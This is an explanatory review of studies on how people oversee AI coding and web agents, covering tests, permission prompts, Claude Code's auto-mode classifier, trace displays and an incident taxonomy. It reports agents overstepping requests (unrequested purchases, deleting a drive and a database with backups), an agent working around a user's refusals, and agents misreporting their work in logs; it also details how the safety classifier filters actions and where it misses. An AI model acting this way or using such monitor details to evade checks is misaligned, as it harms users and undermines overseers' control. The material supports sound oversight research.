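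### Passing tests as proof

Because reading every line takes so long, many of the developers looked for shortcuts. Some checked the agent's plan and assumed that it had followed it. Others skimmed the code for anything odd. Several relied on tests and treated a pass as proof that the code was right.

A software test runs the code on a known input and compares the result with the expected one. Developers can run hundreds of tests in the time it takes to read a page of code, and a failure usually points to where the problem is. A pass is weaker evidence, because it shows only that the code worked in the cases someone thought to test.

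Suppose a shop asks an agent to write code that gives 10% off orders of $100 or more. The agent misreads the rule and gives the discount only on orders above $100. Tests with orders of $50 and $150 both pass, although a customer who spends exactly $100 pays $10 too much. A test for $100 would expose the error, but only if whoever writes it understands the rule. If the agent writes the tests too, it may repeat its misreading and expect no discount at $100, so the incorrect code would pass every test.

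Some requirements are also hard to express as tests. Code can return the right answer but be slow, insecure or difficult for the next developer to change. Dhanorkar and colleagues cite earlier studies in which agents' software repairs passed the tests but were broken, and warn that an agent can reach the right output for the wrong reasons.

Several participants knew that this shortcut depends on the quality of the tests. One argued that nobody needs to read the code if people review the tests, take full responsibility for them and make sure they capture everything the designer wants. Developers could then replace code freely, but someone would first have to write down every requirement, including those that experienced developers normally take for granted. This may be quick for a small function with clear rules, but for a large program it could take longer than reading the code.

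Relying on tests isn't always over-reliance, since reading every line may waste time if the tests are good or a fault would do little harm. The interviewers asked developers how they worked but didn't inspect their code, so the number of faults that got through is unknown. Usage statistics have a similar weakness. In Anthropic's data, a session can count as a "verified success" partly because the tests passed, but the company can't see whether anyone later used the code.

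### Work for the reviewer

In most companies, another developer reviews new code before it goes into the product, so an agent can save its user effort while giving the reviewer more work. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, looked for this effect in records from 718 companies between January 2021 and March 2026. The companies adopted AI tools at different times, so the researchers could compare changes at companies that had just adopted a tool with changes at companies that had adopted it earlier or had not yet done so. This method assumes that the companies would have changed in similar ways without the tools.

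| Change after adoption | Coding assistants | Coding agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code added | +12%, not significant | +30% |
| Saved changes (commits) | +9% | +20% |
| Changes submitted for review (pull requests) | +5%, not significant | +23% |
| Completed tasks and projects | Small rise, not significant | Small rise, not significant |

Companies that adopted agents produced much more code but finished few or no extra tasks. The estimates for agents rule out a rise of more than 12% in finished work. After adoption, reviews took longer, reviewers left more comments and a larger share of the code needed revision. Chen and Stratton conclude that review had become a bottleneck. They found no sign that developers were taking on bigger tasks, which would have made a simple count misleading.

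This result is compatible with the large time saving in the Copilot experiment, where Appelt and Glauben timed individual developers on set tasks. A company's output also depends on everyone who has to approve the code, and a NASA-TLX questionnaire filled in by the agent's user would not measure the reviewer's extra work. The company figures also average over employees who hardly used the tools, so they probably understate what a regular user gains.

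### Learning with AI help

A careful review does little good if the reviewer doesn't understand the code. One participant in the Microsoft study had released a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier. They reviewed every line and thought the code "looked legit". Another usually trusted what the agent said about unfamiliar libraries (collections of ready-made code) because they had no way to judge it. A third gave the same prompt to two agents and felt more confident when they agreed, although two agents can make the same mistake.

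Knowledge also seems to help people get good results from an agent. In Anthropic's data, sessions in which the user appeared to be a novice at the task ended in verified success 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for users with at least intermediate knowledge. When a session ran into trouble, novices gave up 19% of the time and the others 5% to 7%. The researchers compared sessions with similar kinds of work, but they judged both expertise and success from the same conversations, so a session that went well may have made its user seem more expert.

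In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested whether people still acquire such knowledge when AI helps them. The 52 participants all used Python at least once a week but had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. Half could use a chat assistant built on GPT-4o that could see their code and write a complete solution on request. The other half had no AI. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for two tasks, one of which was to write a timer that prints each passing second while other functions run. Both groups then took a quiz on Trio without using AI.

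Anthropic, where Tamkin works, reports an average quiz score of 50% for people who had used AI and 67% for those who hadn't. The paper also puts the gap at 17%, but its figure of 4.15 points on a 27-point quiz comes to about 15%. The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.01) and was largest on questions about finding and diagnosing errors. People without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them on their own, which probably helped them learn.

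The AI group finished only about two minutes faster, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant. The time limit may also have made the difference look smaller, because four of the 26 people without AI didn't finish the second task, while everyone with AI did. In an earlier pilot with 20 people, the AI group was significantly faster, but many people in the other group had struggled with basic Python syntax. Shen and Tamkin added syntax hints before the main trial.

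Results varied widely within the AI group. From screen recordings, the researchers sorted 24 of its members by how they had used the assistant:

| Use of the assistant | People | Average minutes | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Began with a question or two, then had it write all the code | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly fix or check their code | 4 | 31 | 24% |
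| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 | 65% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 | 86% |

The twelve people in the last three groups averaged about 69%, roughly the same as people without AI, while the twelve in the first three averaged about 33%. Asking for explanations added little time, since both halves averaged 23 to 24 minutes. Only the four people who delegated everything from the start were clearly quicker. The two people with the highest scores also had the assistant write their code, but then asked questions about it.

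These groups are tiny, and people chose how to use the assistant. Those who asked about concepts may have known more to begin with or cared more about learning. The trial shows that access to AI reduced learning on average, but not that the people who delegated would have learned more if they had asked for explanations. To test that, researchers would have to randomly assign people to different ways of using the assistant.

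The instructions may also have encouraged delegation. Participants received a flat $150 and had to work as fast as they could, so those who delegated everything were doing what the researchers had asked. The quiz came straight after the tasks, so it didn't measure what participants remembered a month later. A low score also matters little to someone who will never use Trio again. More than half of the participants had at least seven years of coding experience, although Anthropic describes them as mostly junior, and people without AI scored higher at every level of experience.

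The assistant in this trial was a chatbot, which makes it more like Copilot's Ask mode than its Agent mode. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to reduce learning more, because people can finish the work with even less thought about how to do it, but they didn't test this. Brownfield onboarding would be a useful setting for a test, because newcomers may have to work with the same code for years. Finishing their first tasks in less than half the time could leave them worse off if they learn much less about the code. Repeating the Copilot comparison with a quiz on the code at the end would show whether they learn less.

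## Permission prompts in Claude Code

A coding agent can delete files or publish private data before anyone reviews the code it wrote. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally guarded against this with permission prompts, stopping to ask for the user's approval before it ran a command or changed a file. Most of these requests are harmless, so users get used to approving them and stop paying close attention, which Anthropic calls approval fatigue. In August 2026, Anthropic changed the default on most of its subscriptions to a setting in which a second AI model reviews the agent's riskier actions and the user sees far fewer prompts.

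### The settings as levels

Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* lists six modes. The last column of the table below gives each mode's level on the ten-level list. At level 5, the machine acts if the person approves, and at level 7, it acts and then tells the person.

| Mode | What the agent does without asking | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Reads files | 5 for nearly everything else |
| Accept edits | Also edits files and runs common file commands | 7 for these, 5 for the rest |
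| Plan | Researches and writes a plan, but normally edits nothing until the user approves it | 5 for the plan as a whole |
| Auto | Nearly everything, unless the second model blocks it | 7 |
| Don't ask | Only what the user approved in advance, and it skips the rest | 7 for those actions |
| Bypass permissions | Nearly everything, with no check | 7 |

Auto and bypass modes have the same rating because the ten levels describe only how a person and a machine divide the work, and auto mode differs from bypass mode by adding a second machine. In manual mode the user is the approver, the fourth of Feng's roles, while in auto mode a program does most of the approving.

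In plan mode, the user reads one document instead of dozens of commands. According to newer Anthropic documentation, approving the plan also sets the mode for the rest of the job. The user can have the agent ask about each edit or let it continue in auto mode, so a single approval can move all later work from level 5 to level 7.

Auto mode applies the user's rules first, so commands the user has banned are still blocked. The agent can then read files and edit the project freely, since the user can review and undo those edits later. Most other actions go to the second model, the classifier. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the classifier has a fast filter that errs towards blocking and a slower stage that reasons about whatever the filter flagged. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations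 can't lead it to a bad decision. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and looks for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the permission prompts return.

### Why auto-approval and interruptions rose together

Before auto mode existed, users who were tired of prompts could turn on auto-approve. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) reports that users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

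More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. Anthropic found that users with around 10 sessions interrupted 5% of turns, and more experienced users around 9%. A turn is a stretch of work that ends when the agent finishes, the agent asks a question or the user stops it.

The two figures can rise together because approving and interrupting are two ways of supervising the same agent. A user in manual mode who sees that the agent is about to edit the wrong file can refuse at the prompt and does not need to interrupt. With auto-approve there is no prompt, so the user has to interrupt the agent while it works.

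This switch probably doesn't explain the whole rise. Suppose that the interruption rate under each setting stayed the same, and only the share of auto-approved work grew, from 20% to 40%. For the overall rate to go from 5% to 9%, users would have to interrupt 21% of turns with auto-approve and only 1% without it:

0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 21% = 5%

0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 21% = 9%

A gap that large seems unlikely, so experienced users probably also interrupt more under the same setting. Anthropic suggests that they know better when to step in, or that they take on harder tasks, which need more human input.

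Users sometimes interrupt the agent for reasons other than catching a mistake. When Anthropic had a language model sort the reasons for 500,000 interruptions, the most common (32%) was to supply missing technical context or corrections. In 17% of cases the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user had enough help to carry on alone.

The experienced users are also unusually heavy users. The figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by the time of publication had averaged about five a day. People who use an agent that much may have been more willing to trust it from the start. Manual approval was the default at the time, so some of the rise may also come from people finding the setting they preferred.

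Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversee Claude Code by actively monitoring it. The figures fit this view but don't show how much harm the interruptions prevented. Interrupting also comes too late for some actions. A user who notices a bad edit after a minute can reverse it, but may not be able to recover a deleted database.

The agent also stopped on its own to ask questions, more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. Anthropic considers this an important kind of oversight. However, according to Anthropic's current documentation, auto mode nudges the agent to keep working without asking clarifying questions, so users who switch to it may lose some of that oversight.

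### What a 97% approval rate shows

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reported that users approved 97% of permission prompts. The company had earlier reported 93%. It argues that such a high rate suggests many people approve prompts by reflex.

The approval rate alone can't prove that. Suppose that 5 of every 1,000 requests are dangerous. A perfect reviewer would approve the other 995, or 99.5%, which is higher than the real rate. Real users refuse about 30 in 1,000, and they could have good reasons for all 30, such as a command that is safe but useless. But the rate would be the same if they refused 30 harmless requests and approved all five dangerous ones.

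Anthropic also compares prompts with plans, 39% of which users reject. This shows that users object when the agent gives them something substantial to read. But a plan contains many choices to disagree with, and users normally ask for changes by rejecting it. A request to run the project's tests contains much less to disagree with, so some of the gap in rejection rates would exist even if people read every prompt carefully.

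The settings people choose are better evidence that they find the prompts a burden. Anthropic reports that 62% of users had either used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands (typed instructions to the computer). A quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode, which the company's documentation recommends only for isolated environments, where the agent can't reach anything important. Some of those sessions may well have been isolated, so the figure doesn't measure how often people used the mode recklessly.

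### One dangerous command per tester

To find out whether people would notice a dangerous request, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers believed they were taking part in a coding study, and worked in a test environment rather than on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not what the evaluation was about. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved the dangerous command, which never ran.

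The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and auto mode blocked 937 of them (89%). Anthropic also reports how many commands only one of the two caught, and the rest of the table follows by subtraction.

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

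The table also shows that human review would add little to auto mode. The testers caught six of the 116 commands that auto mode missed. Using both would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to only 89.6% and brought back all of the prompts.

At these rates, people would catch about 0.7 of the five dangerous requests in the 1,000 (5 × 0.136) and let 4.3 through. Auto mode would catch about 4.5 (5 × 0.89) and let about 0.5 through. In an earlier test on 10,000 of its employees' actions, Anthropic found that the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless ones. At that rate, auto mode would also block about four of the 995 harmless requests, so nearly half of its blocks would be false alarms. After a false alarm, the agent would usually try again without taking up the user's time.

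Manual approval takes much more effort. If each of the 1,000 prompts takes five seconds, the user spends 83 minutes on them, or about two hours for every dangerous action caught. The five seconds and the five dangerous requests are invented, but with any similar values the user still clicks a lot for very little protection.

The testers also caught fewer of the dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. This is consistent with approval fatigue, but each tester saw only one planted command, so the comparison is between different people. Those who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked through fastest from the start.

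### How far to trust the trial

Planting a known danger is a much better test than counting approvals, because the right response is clearly to refuse. With over a thousand testers, chance alone can't explain a 75-point gap. The main doubt is whether the testers behaved like developers at work.

The testers had little reason to care what happened to the test environment, much like the paid online workers in Ziadeh and Knoche's review. A developer whose own files are at risk would probably catch more than 13.6%. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more careful, and the command was clearly dangerous.

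The 89% may also be too high for real work. In Anthropic's tests before the launch, the classifier missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. In most of the misses the company examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. For instance, a user who asks an agent to tidy up code hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. The company has since improved the classifier, but such cases remain harder to judge than an obviously destructive command. Anthropic wrote at the time that auto mode was "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully reviews every action.

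Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded how serious any harm was and whether the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

This comparison is weaker evidence than the trial. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions. If the safety systems flagged auto mode sessions three times as often as other sessions, the share of all sessions with serious harm would be slightly higher in auto mode, even though the share of flagged sessions is lower.

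Anthropic also has an interest in the result, because it sells the agent and people who don't have to approve each action can leave it running for longer. It says that teams and companies that adopted auto mode submit about 25% more code changes. None of this makes the numbers wrong, but an independent replication with developers working on their own code would be more convincing.

### Two tests in which people did better

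People caught far more in two tests unconnected to Anthropic, though both also differed from normal work. *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (Wauters, 2026) analysed 409,000 decisions from over 40,000 plays of a public browser game in which players approve or deny a coding agent's commands against the clock. The average player missed a third of the threats.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested 113 people from outside the software industry. Each supervised an imaginary assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass, went beyond what the user had asked for.

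| Test | Requests that people should have refused | Share they refused |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's trial | One per session | 13.6% |
| Yan, group asked about every action | 7 of 18 | 59.6% |
| Wauters's game | About a third | About two-thirds |

In the two tests with better results, bad requests were far more common than in real work, and players of the game knew they were looking for threats. They caught 88% of the obviously destructive commands, while Anthropic's testers caught 13.6% of commands that the company describes as clearly dangerous. The commands and the people were different, but a gap this wide suggests that the testers' main problem was a lack of attention, not a lack of knowledge. People are bad at watching for something that almost never happens, as Bainbridge pointed out about process plants.

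The game also measured how often players blocked safe commands, which the other approval figures leave out. About 35% of players caught every threat, but only 21% did so while blocking no more than a fifth of the safe commands. Another 7% approved everything. Players blocked a routine command for deleting old build files 45% of the time. In real work, this under-reliance would slow the agent down and probably lead its user to turn the prompts off.

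Yan's experiment also tested whether fewer prompts make people more careful. One group had to allow or refuse each of the 18 actions. For a second group, a language model let eight actions through and passed the other ten to the user, including all seven overreaching ones. People in the second group had fewer decisions to make but still approved 46% of the overreaching actions, compared with 40% in the first group. A third group wrote standing rules in advance, mostly chose "ask me", and approved 67% of the overreaching actions they were asked about.

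Cutting the number of prompts therefore didn't improve people's judgement, at least in a session of about 11 minutes, which may be too short to cause much fatigue. Some approvals may not have been mistakes. For example, nearly everyone let the assistant call the airport to confirm the flight, which the task hadn't asked for but many travellers would welcome. Still, the automated review identified every overreaching action, but users let almost half of them through. Claude Code's auto mode avoids this weakness because it normally sends blocked actions back to the agent instead of to the user.

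### What developers say about their approvals

Developers describe their own habits more favourably than the trial would suggest. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permissions. Participants could choose more than one answer:

| Answer | Share of 107 |
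|---|---|
| Read requests carefully | 47.7% |
| Skim them | 33.6% |
| Approve by default | 20.6% |
| Have become less careful over time | 33.6% |
| Check requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully | 76.6% |

Because people tend to overstate how careful they are, Salerno and colleagues suspect that more than a third have become less careful. The interviews show how this happens. One person worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after repeatedly seeing similar requests. Another said that prompts defeat the point of a fast tool because "every 10 seconds I have to click something". A third person stopped reading the prompts when a deadline was three hours away.

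These accounts matter for products that learn from past approvals. Someone who has clicked "allow" 50 times may want the agent to take that kind of action without asking, or may only have been in a hurry. Salerno and colleagues argue that designers shouldn't treat repeated approval as a preference. A refusal can be just as ambiguous. After one interviewee refused several requests, the agent stopped asking and carried on another way, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether it was still staying within the limits.

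Developers who carefully review an agent's code don't seem to be much more careful with its permission prompts. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Reviewing the code can't make up for careless approvals, because deleting a file or sending data elsewhere may leave no trace in the code.

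Developers who gave their agents more autonomy also tended to approve more actions without close review, and they didn't use more safeguards to compensate. This complicates Anthropic's account of experienced users replacing approval with monitoring but doesn't contradict it, since 57% of the developers said they watched the agent's output and stepped in when needed. Unlike limits set in advance, though, monitoring doesn't protect users while they are looking at something else.

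Developers who knew about the risks weren't more careful either. Among those who had heard of a security or privacy problem with agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of the others. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how long and how often people had used agents. Awareness probably doesn't cause careless approval, and the groups may differ in some other way that explains the gap, such as the kind of work they do.

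Some prompts are also nearly impossible to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging or exposing people's files. In 80 of them, the user had turned on auto-approve, and in 31, the prompt didn't make the command's effect clear. A short, ordinary-looking command can start a long program that the prompt doesn't show. Reading such a prompt more carefully wouldn't help much, but it would help if the prompt listed the files about to be deleted.

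### How routine approval raises the de facto level

If a person in manual mode approves every prompt regardless of its content, the agent does what it would have done in bypass mode, a few seconds later. The prompt then only informs the user of what is about to happen, so the level of automation is in practice close to 7 rather than 5. This is arguably worse than openly choosing level 7, because the user and their employer may believe that someone is checking the agent's actions and see no need for other safeguards.

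The de facto level can differ between types of action. A developer who reads every request to delete something but clicks through requests to run tests is at level 5 for deletions and about level 7 for tests. This is a sensible way to use limited attention, and it would produce a very high approval rate. Most of the practitioners surveyed by Salerno and colleagues say they work somewhat like this. The danger is that a harmful action may look like a routine one.

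Choosing "always allow" also raises the level of automation, and the choice stays in effect afterward. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) points out that such choices reduce fatigue but silently widen what the agent can do. A user who chooses "always allow" during a small experiment may have forgotten about it by the time the agent works on something important.

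*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes grading banks' agents by how automated they are in practice, from T0 to T4 (the most automated). At T2 a person approves every material action, and at T3 the agent handles the whole task and asks for help when it is unsure. If the logs show that people approve by reflex, the agent counts as T3, even if its settings require approval for everything.

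Hsu and colleagues suggest checking the logs for signs such as how long people take to approve proposals and how often they edit or reject them. Each of these can be misleading, because a 3% rejection rate could mean careless reviewers or a good agent, and a two-second approval is reasonable for a familiar command. Hsu and colleagues also suggest a test that is essentially Anthropic's trial run on the people who do the job. They would periodically insert proposals that are wrong but harmless, intercept them before they take effect, and count how many the reviewers catch.

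Such a test would measure what share of planted errors a bank's own staff catch under their normal workload and with real consequences. It would also show whether training, better prompts or fewer prompts help. If the reviewers caught as few of the errors as Anthropic's testers did, the bank could no longer count their approvals as a safeguard and would need another, such as blocking certain actions in software. Hsu and colleagues note that a well-built T4 agent, which works without approval but can stop safely when something goes wrong, may be safer than a T3 agent that depends on an inattentive person.

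## Checking agents that work without step-by-step approval

When an agent asks for few approvals, its user mostly has to find mistakes afterwards by reading a record, or trace. The trace lists the agent's plan and actions, with summaries and screenshots of the pages it visited. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of 12 people each on how well people find errors in traces and whether a better display helps. All three used Microsoft's Magentic-UI.

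The first study drew on the same sessions as Mozannar and colleagues' paper on the system, which included the pizza, tuna recipe and aquarium tasks. Although participants could correct the agent and try again, many still ended with a wrong result. One of nine completed pizza orders was wrong, as were five of ten recipe lists and ten of twelve aquarium calculations.

### What it takes to find an error

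The aquarium errand asked how much a family of four would save by buying annual passes instead of daily tickets for four visits. To find a mistake in the agent's answer, a person has to do several things:

1. **Work out what the answer depends on.** This includes the ticket price for each age, but also details missing from the request, such as whether the family lives in Washington State, where residents pay a different price.
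2. **Find where the agent settled each point.** The relevant line may be among dozens of clicks and page descriptions.
3. **Compare the agent's account with the evidence.** In one pizza order, the log listed three items added to the basket. The basket held only two, but the person believed the log.
4. **Notice what is missing.** In six runs, the agent couldn't find the youth ticket price and estimated it. Only three people noticed.
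5. **Decide whether the problem matters, and fix it.** The three who noticed the estimate never got the correct answer.

A full record makes the second step slow, and a summary may leave out what went wrong. Some practitioners whom Salerno and colleagues interviewed skip the agent's displayed reasoning altogether because there is too much of it.

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, studied where such checks fail in programming. They gave 36 people six short Python tasks each, with an agent that wrote the code. In two of the tasks, the code had a "silent" defect that the supplied tests didn't catch. For example, a billing program ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. The researchers warned participants in the instructions that the tests covered only basic functions.

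| How far people got | Tasks with a silent defect (of 71) |
|---|---|
| Did some check beyond the supplied tests | 65 |
| Checked something relevant to the requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

People fixed two more defects without a targeted check, bringing the total to 28, or 39%. The biggest drop is between the first two rows. In 23 tasks, people reran the given example or asked the agent to check its own code, without thinking about what might be wrong. In the billing task, entering a charge and an equal refund would have exposed the fault, because the balance should then be zero.

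Participants' confidence did little to help identify the defects they had missed. In 34 of the 43 tasks where the defect survived, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Skill mattered more, with advanced programmers fixing 57% of the defects and beginners 17%, though one group had only seven people and the other six. Experience with agents made no measurable difference. The defects also varied greatly in difficulty, with success rates from 8% on one task to 75% on another, so the overall rate of 39% is a poor guide to success on other code.

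### Displays that helped and displays that reassured

In their second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested three ways to summarise the record. Participants saw a question, the agent's answer and one of the summaries, and judged whether the answer was correct. They could always open the full record.

- The *flowchart* showed the agent's main steps as linked boxes.
- The *citation* display explained the answer in a paragraph, with links to screenshots.
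- The *specification* listed the requirements that a correct answer had to meet, with a tick beside each one the agent had met, and the assumptions the agent had made.

| Display | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

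Each display had different questions, so those for the specification may have been easier. People also spent the longest on the specification and went back to the full record more often when using it, so the extra reading may explain some of its lead.

People who accepted a wrong answer often wrote that the agent's process looked reasonable. One said that its steps "seem logical". A flowchart encourages this judgement because it shows a sensible sequence of steps, but many of the errors are in how the agent carried out a single step. Plausible plans misled people in the same way in the experiment with six everyday errands.

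For the third study, the researchers combined the specification with the full record. Clicking on a requirement or assumption took the reader to the relevant text and screenshot. Each requirement had a green tick if it was met, a yellow question mark if that was unknown, or a red cross if the evidence contradicted it. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with the standard display and four with the new one, with about five minutes for each. All the answers came from real runs with GPT-5, and half were wrong.

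| | Standard display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Answers judged correctly | 73% | 77% |
| Average time | 233 seconds | 221 seconds |
| Average time when people caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when accepting a right answer (1–7) | 5.05 | 4.71 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1–7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

The gain in accuracy was two answers out of 48. The published averages imply that people caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either display, and that the gain came from two right answers that they rejected only with the standard display.

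The change in confidence is more worrying. With the standard display, people felt less sure when they accepted a wrong answer than when they accepted a right one, and that doubt could have prompted them to check again. With the new display, this difference disappeared. The study is small, though. The 95% interval for the rise in confidence on wrong answers only just excludes zero, and the interval for finding errors faster includes zero.

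Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green ticks contributed to the false confidence. The researchers made the checklists by hand but based them on the agent's account, so a requirement got a tick even when the agent wrongly reported meeting it. An automatic system that relied on the same account would repeat the error.

The list of assumptions seems more promising. Participants liked it, and some used it to find errors, because it listed choices they wouldn't have thought to look for. A working product would need software to write the list, and the agent may not report its own assumptions. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) introduces a benchmark that tests whether automated monitors can find important choices an agent didn't report and point the user to the evidence.

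All the participants worked for a large technology company and had used agents before. In the third study, many of them redid the task in their own browser, which may have hidden a difference between the displays. Several said they wouldn't go to so much trouble in everyday use, so people might catch fewer errors with either display outside the laboratory.

### Twelve kinds of failure in 695 incidents

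*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examines failures with real consequences, unlike errors missed in a laboratory. It analyses 695 incidents from 2016 to 2026, drawn from two public databases. The paper uses "agent" broadly, so the incidents include chatbots and voice assistants.

The researchers coded incidents as low autonomy, where a person takes part in each contribution the system makes, or high autonomy, where the system leads and the person only delegates, approves or observes. They coded 453 incidents as low and 242 as high. They also sorted the incidents into 12 kinds of failure, and one incident can count under several.

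| Stage | Failure | Low | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| During the work | People don't know that they are dealing with an AI, or in what role | 63 | 25 |
| | They can't tell where information came from or whether anyone checked it | 184 | 40 |
| | They can't see what the agent is doing | 19 | 19 |
| | They can't easily pause, redirect or limit it | 45 | 36 |
| | The agent goes beyond the request | 170 | 91 |
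| When something goes wrong | Nobody notices an error before it has an effect | 114 | 38 |
| | Someone sees the problem but has no time to stop it | 6 | 54 |
| | An attempt to stop the agent or hand over to a person fails | 25 | 17 |
| | The people affected can't undo or correct the result | 22 | 20 |
| Over time | The agent's behaviour drifts | 43 | 13 |
| | Permission for one purpose extends to others | 16 | 28 |
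| | People come to depend on the agent | 49 | 5 |

All 12 failures occurred at both low and high autonomy. Wang and colleagues conclude that higher autonomy changes the form a failure takes, how far it reaches and whether anyone can reverse it. For example, going beyond the request took different forms at the two levels. At low autonomy, an image tool asked to make a student's portrait look more professional lightened her skin and gave her blue eyes. This was offensive, but she could see the picture and discard it. At high autonomy, an agent that a journalist had asked to find cheap eggs bought a dozen for about $31.

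Another agent removed a member from a gym's waiting list while exploring what the booking system would let it do. It couldn't restore the place, and the member had never used the agent. In a third case, an agent was supposed to clear one project's temporary files but deleted an entire section of the user's drive. The command bypassed the recycle bin, attempts to recover the files mostly failed, and displaying the agent's record would not have restored them.

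The finding that every type of failure occurs at both levels is weaker than it sounds. The researchers built the categories from a collection that was two-thirds low-autonomy, and made them broad enough to cover both a misleading sentence and a deleted drive. They acknowledge this and describe the overlap as a property of the taxonomy, not a claim about agents. The two levels are also broad. High autonomy covers both users who approve a plan in advance and users who only read a summary afterwards, although only the first group could have prevented the harm.

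Wang and colleagues also argue that the same model can fail differently on the same task, depending on how its developer sets it up. That is plausible, but the incidents can't prove it because they involve different models, tasks and products. Most of the high-autonomy cases are also more recent, so some of the contrast may come from differences between older and newer products. The researchers propose a better test, which is to change only the settings while keeping the model and task the same.

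These counts aren't failure rates, because the databases record reported harm but not how often people used each system without trouble. The 453 low-autonomy incidents therefore don't show that low autonomy is more dangerous. Journalists are also more likely to cover severe harm and consumer products, and failures that a company catches internally rarely become public. The study also missed relevant cases in the databases. The researchers checked 280 entries that their search had passed over and found that 23 belonged in the study, which suggests that it missed over 200 in total.

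The most striking difference is in failures that someone saw but had no time to stop, which make up 22% of the high-autonomy incidents and 1% of the others. In one such failure, a coding agent deleted a company's database and its backups in about nine seconds. Wang and colleagues draw no conclusion about frequency from such figures, but it is clear enough why these failures happen, since even someone watching carefully can't interrupt an action that finishes before they have read about it.

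### Does overseeing agents wear people down?

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that using agents damages the abilities people need to oversee them. An agent produces plans, commands and explanations faster than anyone can review them, while its user is also pursuing their own goal. Users get tired and take shortcuts, such as treating fluent text or citations as a sign of accuracy. Over time, they do less of the underlying work and lose the skill to recognise mistakes. This argument applies Bainbridge's ironies of automation to agents.

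They also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers often use people's approval to train and evaluate AI systems, so if tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training may reward confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim. The next version would be harder to oversee, and its users would approve even more.

The evidence for the short-term part of the argument is fairly good. It includes approval fatigue and the interviews in which developers took passing tests as proof that code was correct, although Passi co-authored the interview study.

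The feedback loop remains a hypothesis, because the evidence for lasting damage comes mostly from studies of other kinds of AI. Mitchell and colleagues cite an observational study of doctors who performed colonoscopies with AI, and an experiment in which people who wrote essays with a language model showed reduced brain connectivity. The colonoscopy study can't rule out other causes, and the essay experiment may only show that people were doing less of the writing, not that they had lost the ability to write. Shen and Tamkin's trial with programmers is stronger evidence because it assigned people at random, but it tested whether they learned a new skill with a chat assistant, not whether they lost an old one while overseeing an agent.

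Dissanayake and colleagues found that checking can also improve. Participants fixed 28% of the silent defects in the first half of the session and 51% in the second, after seeing how their earlier solutions had done. They didn't check more often, but their checks were better targeted. Some of the improvement probably came from practice, and one participant had begun to suspect a trap. A single session can't rule out a decline over months, but it suggests that people oversee agents better when they find out what they missed.

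Mitchell and colleagues propose six groups of remedies, some for developers and some for the organisations that use agents:

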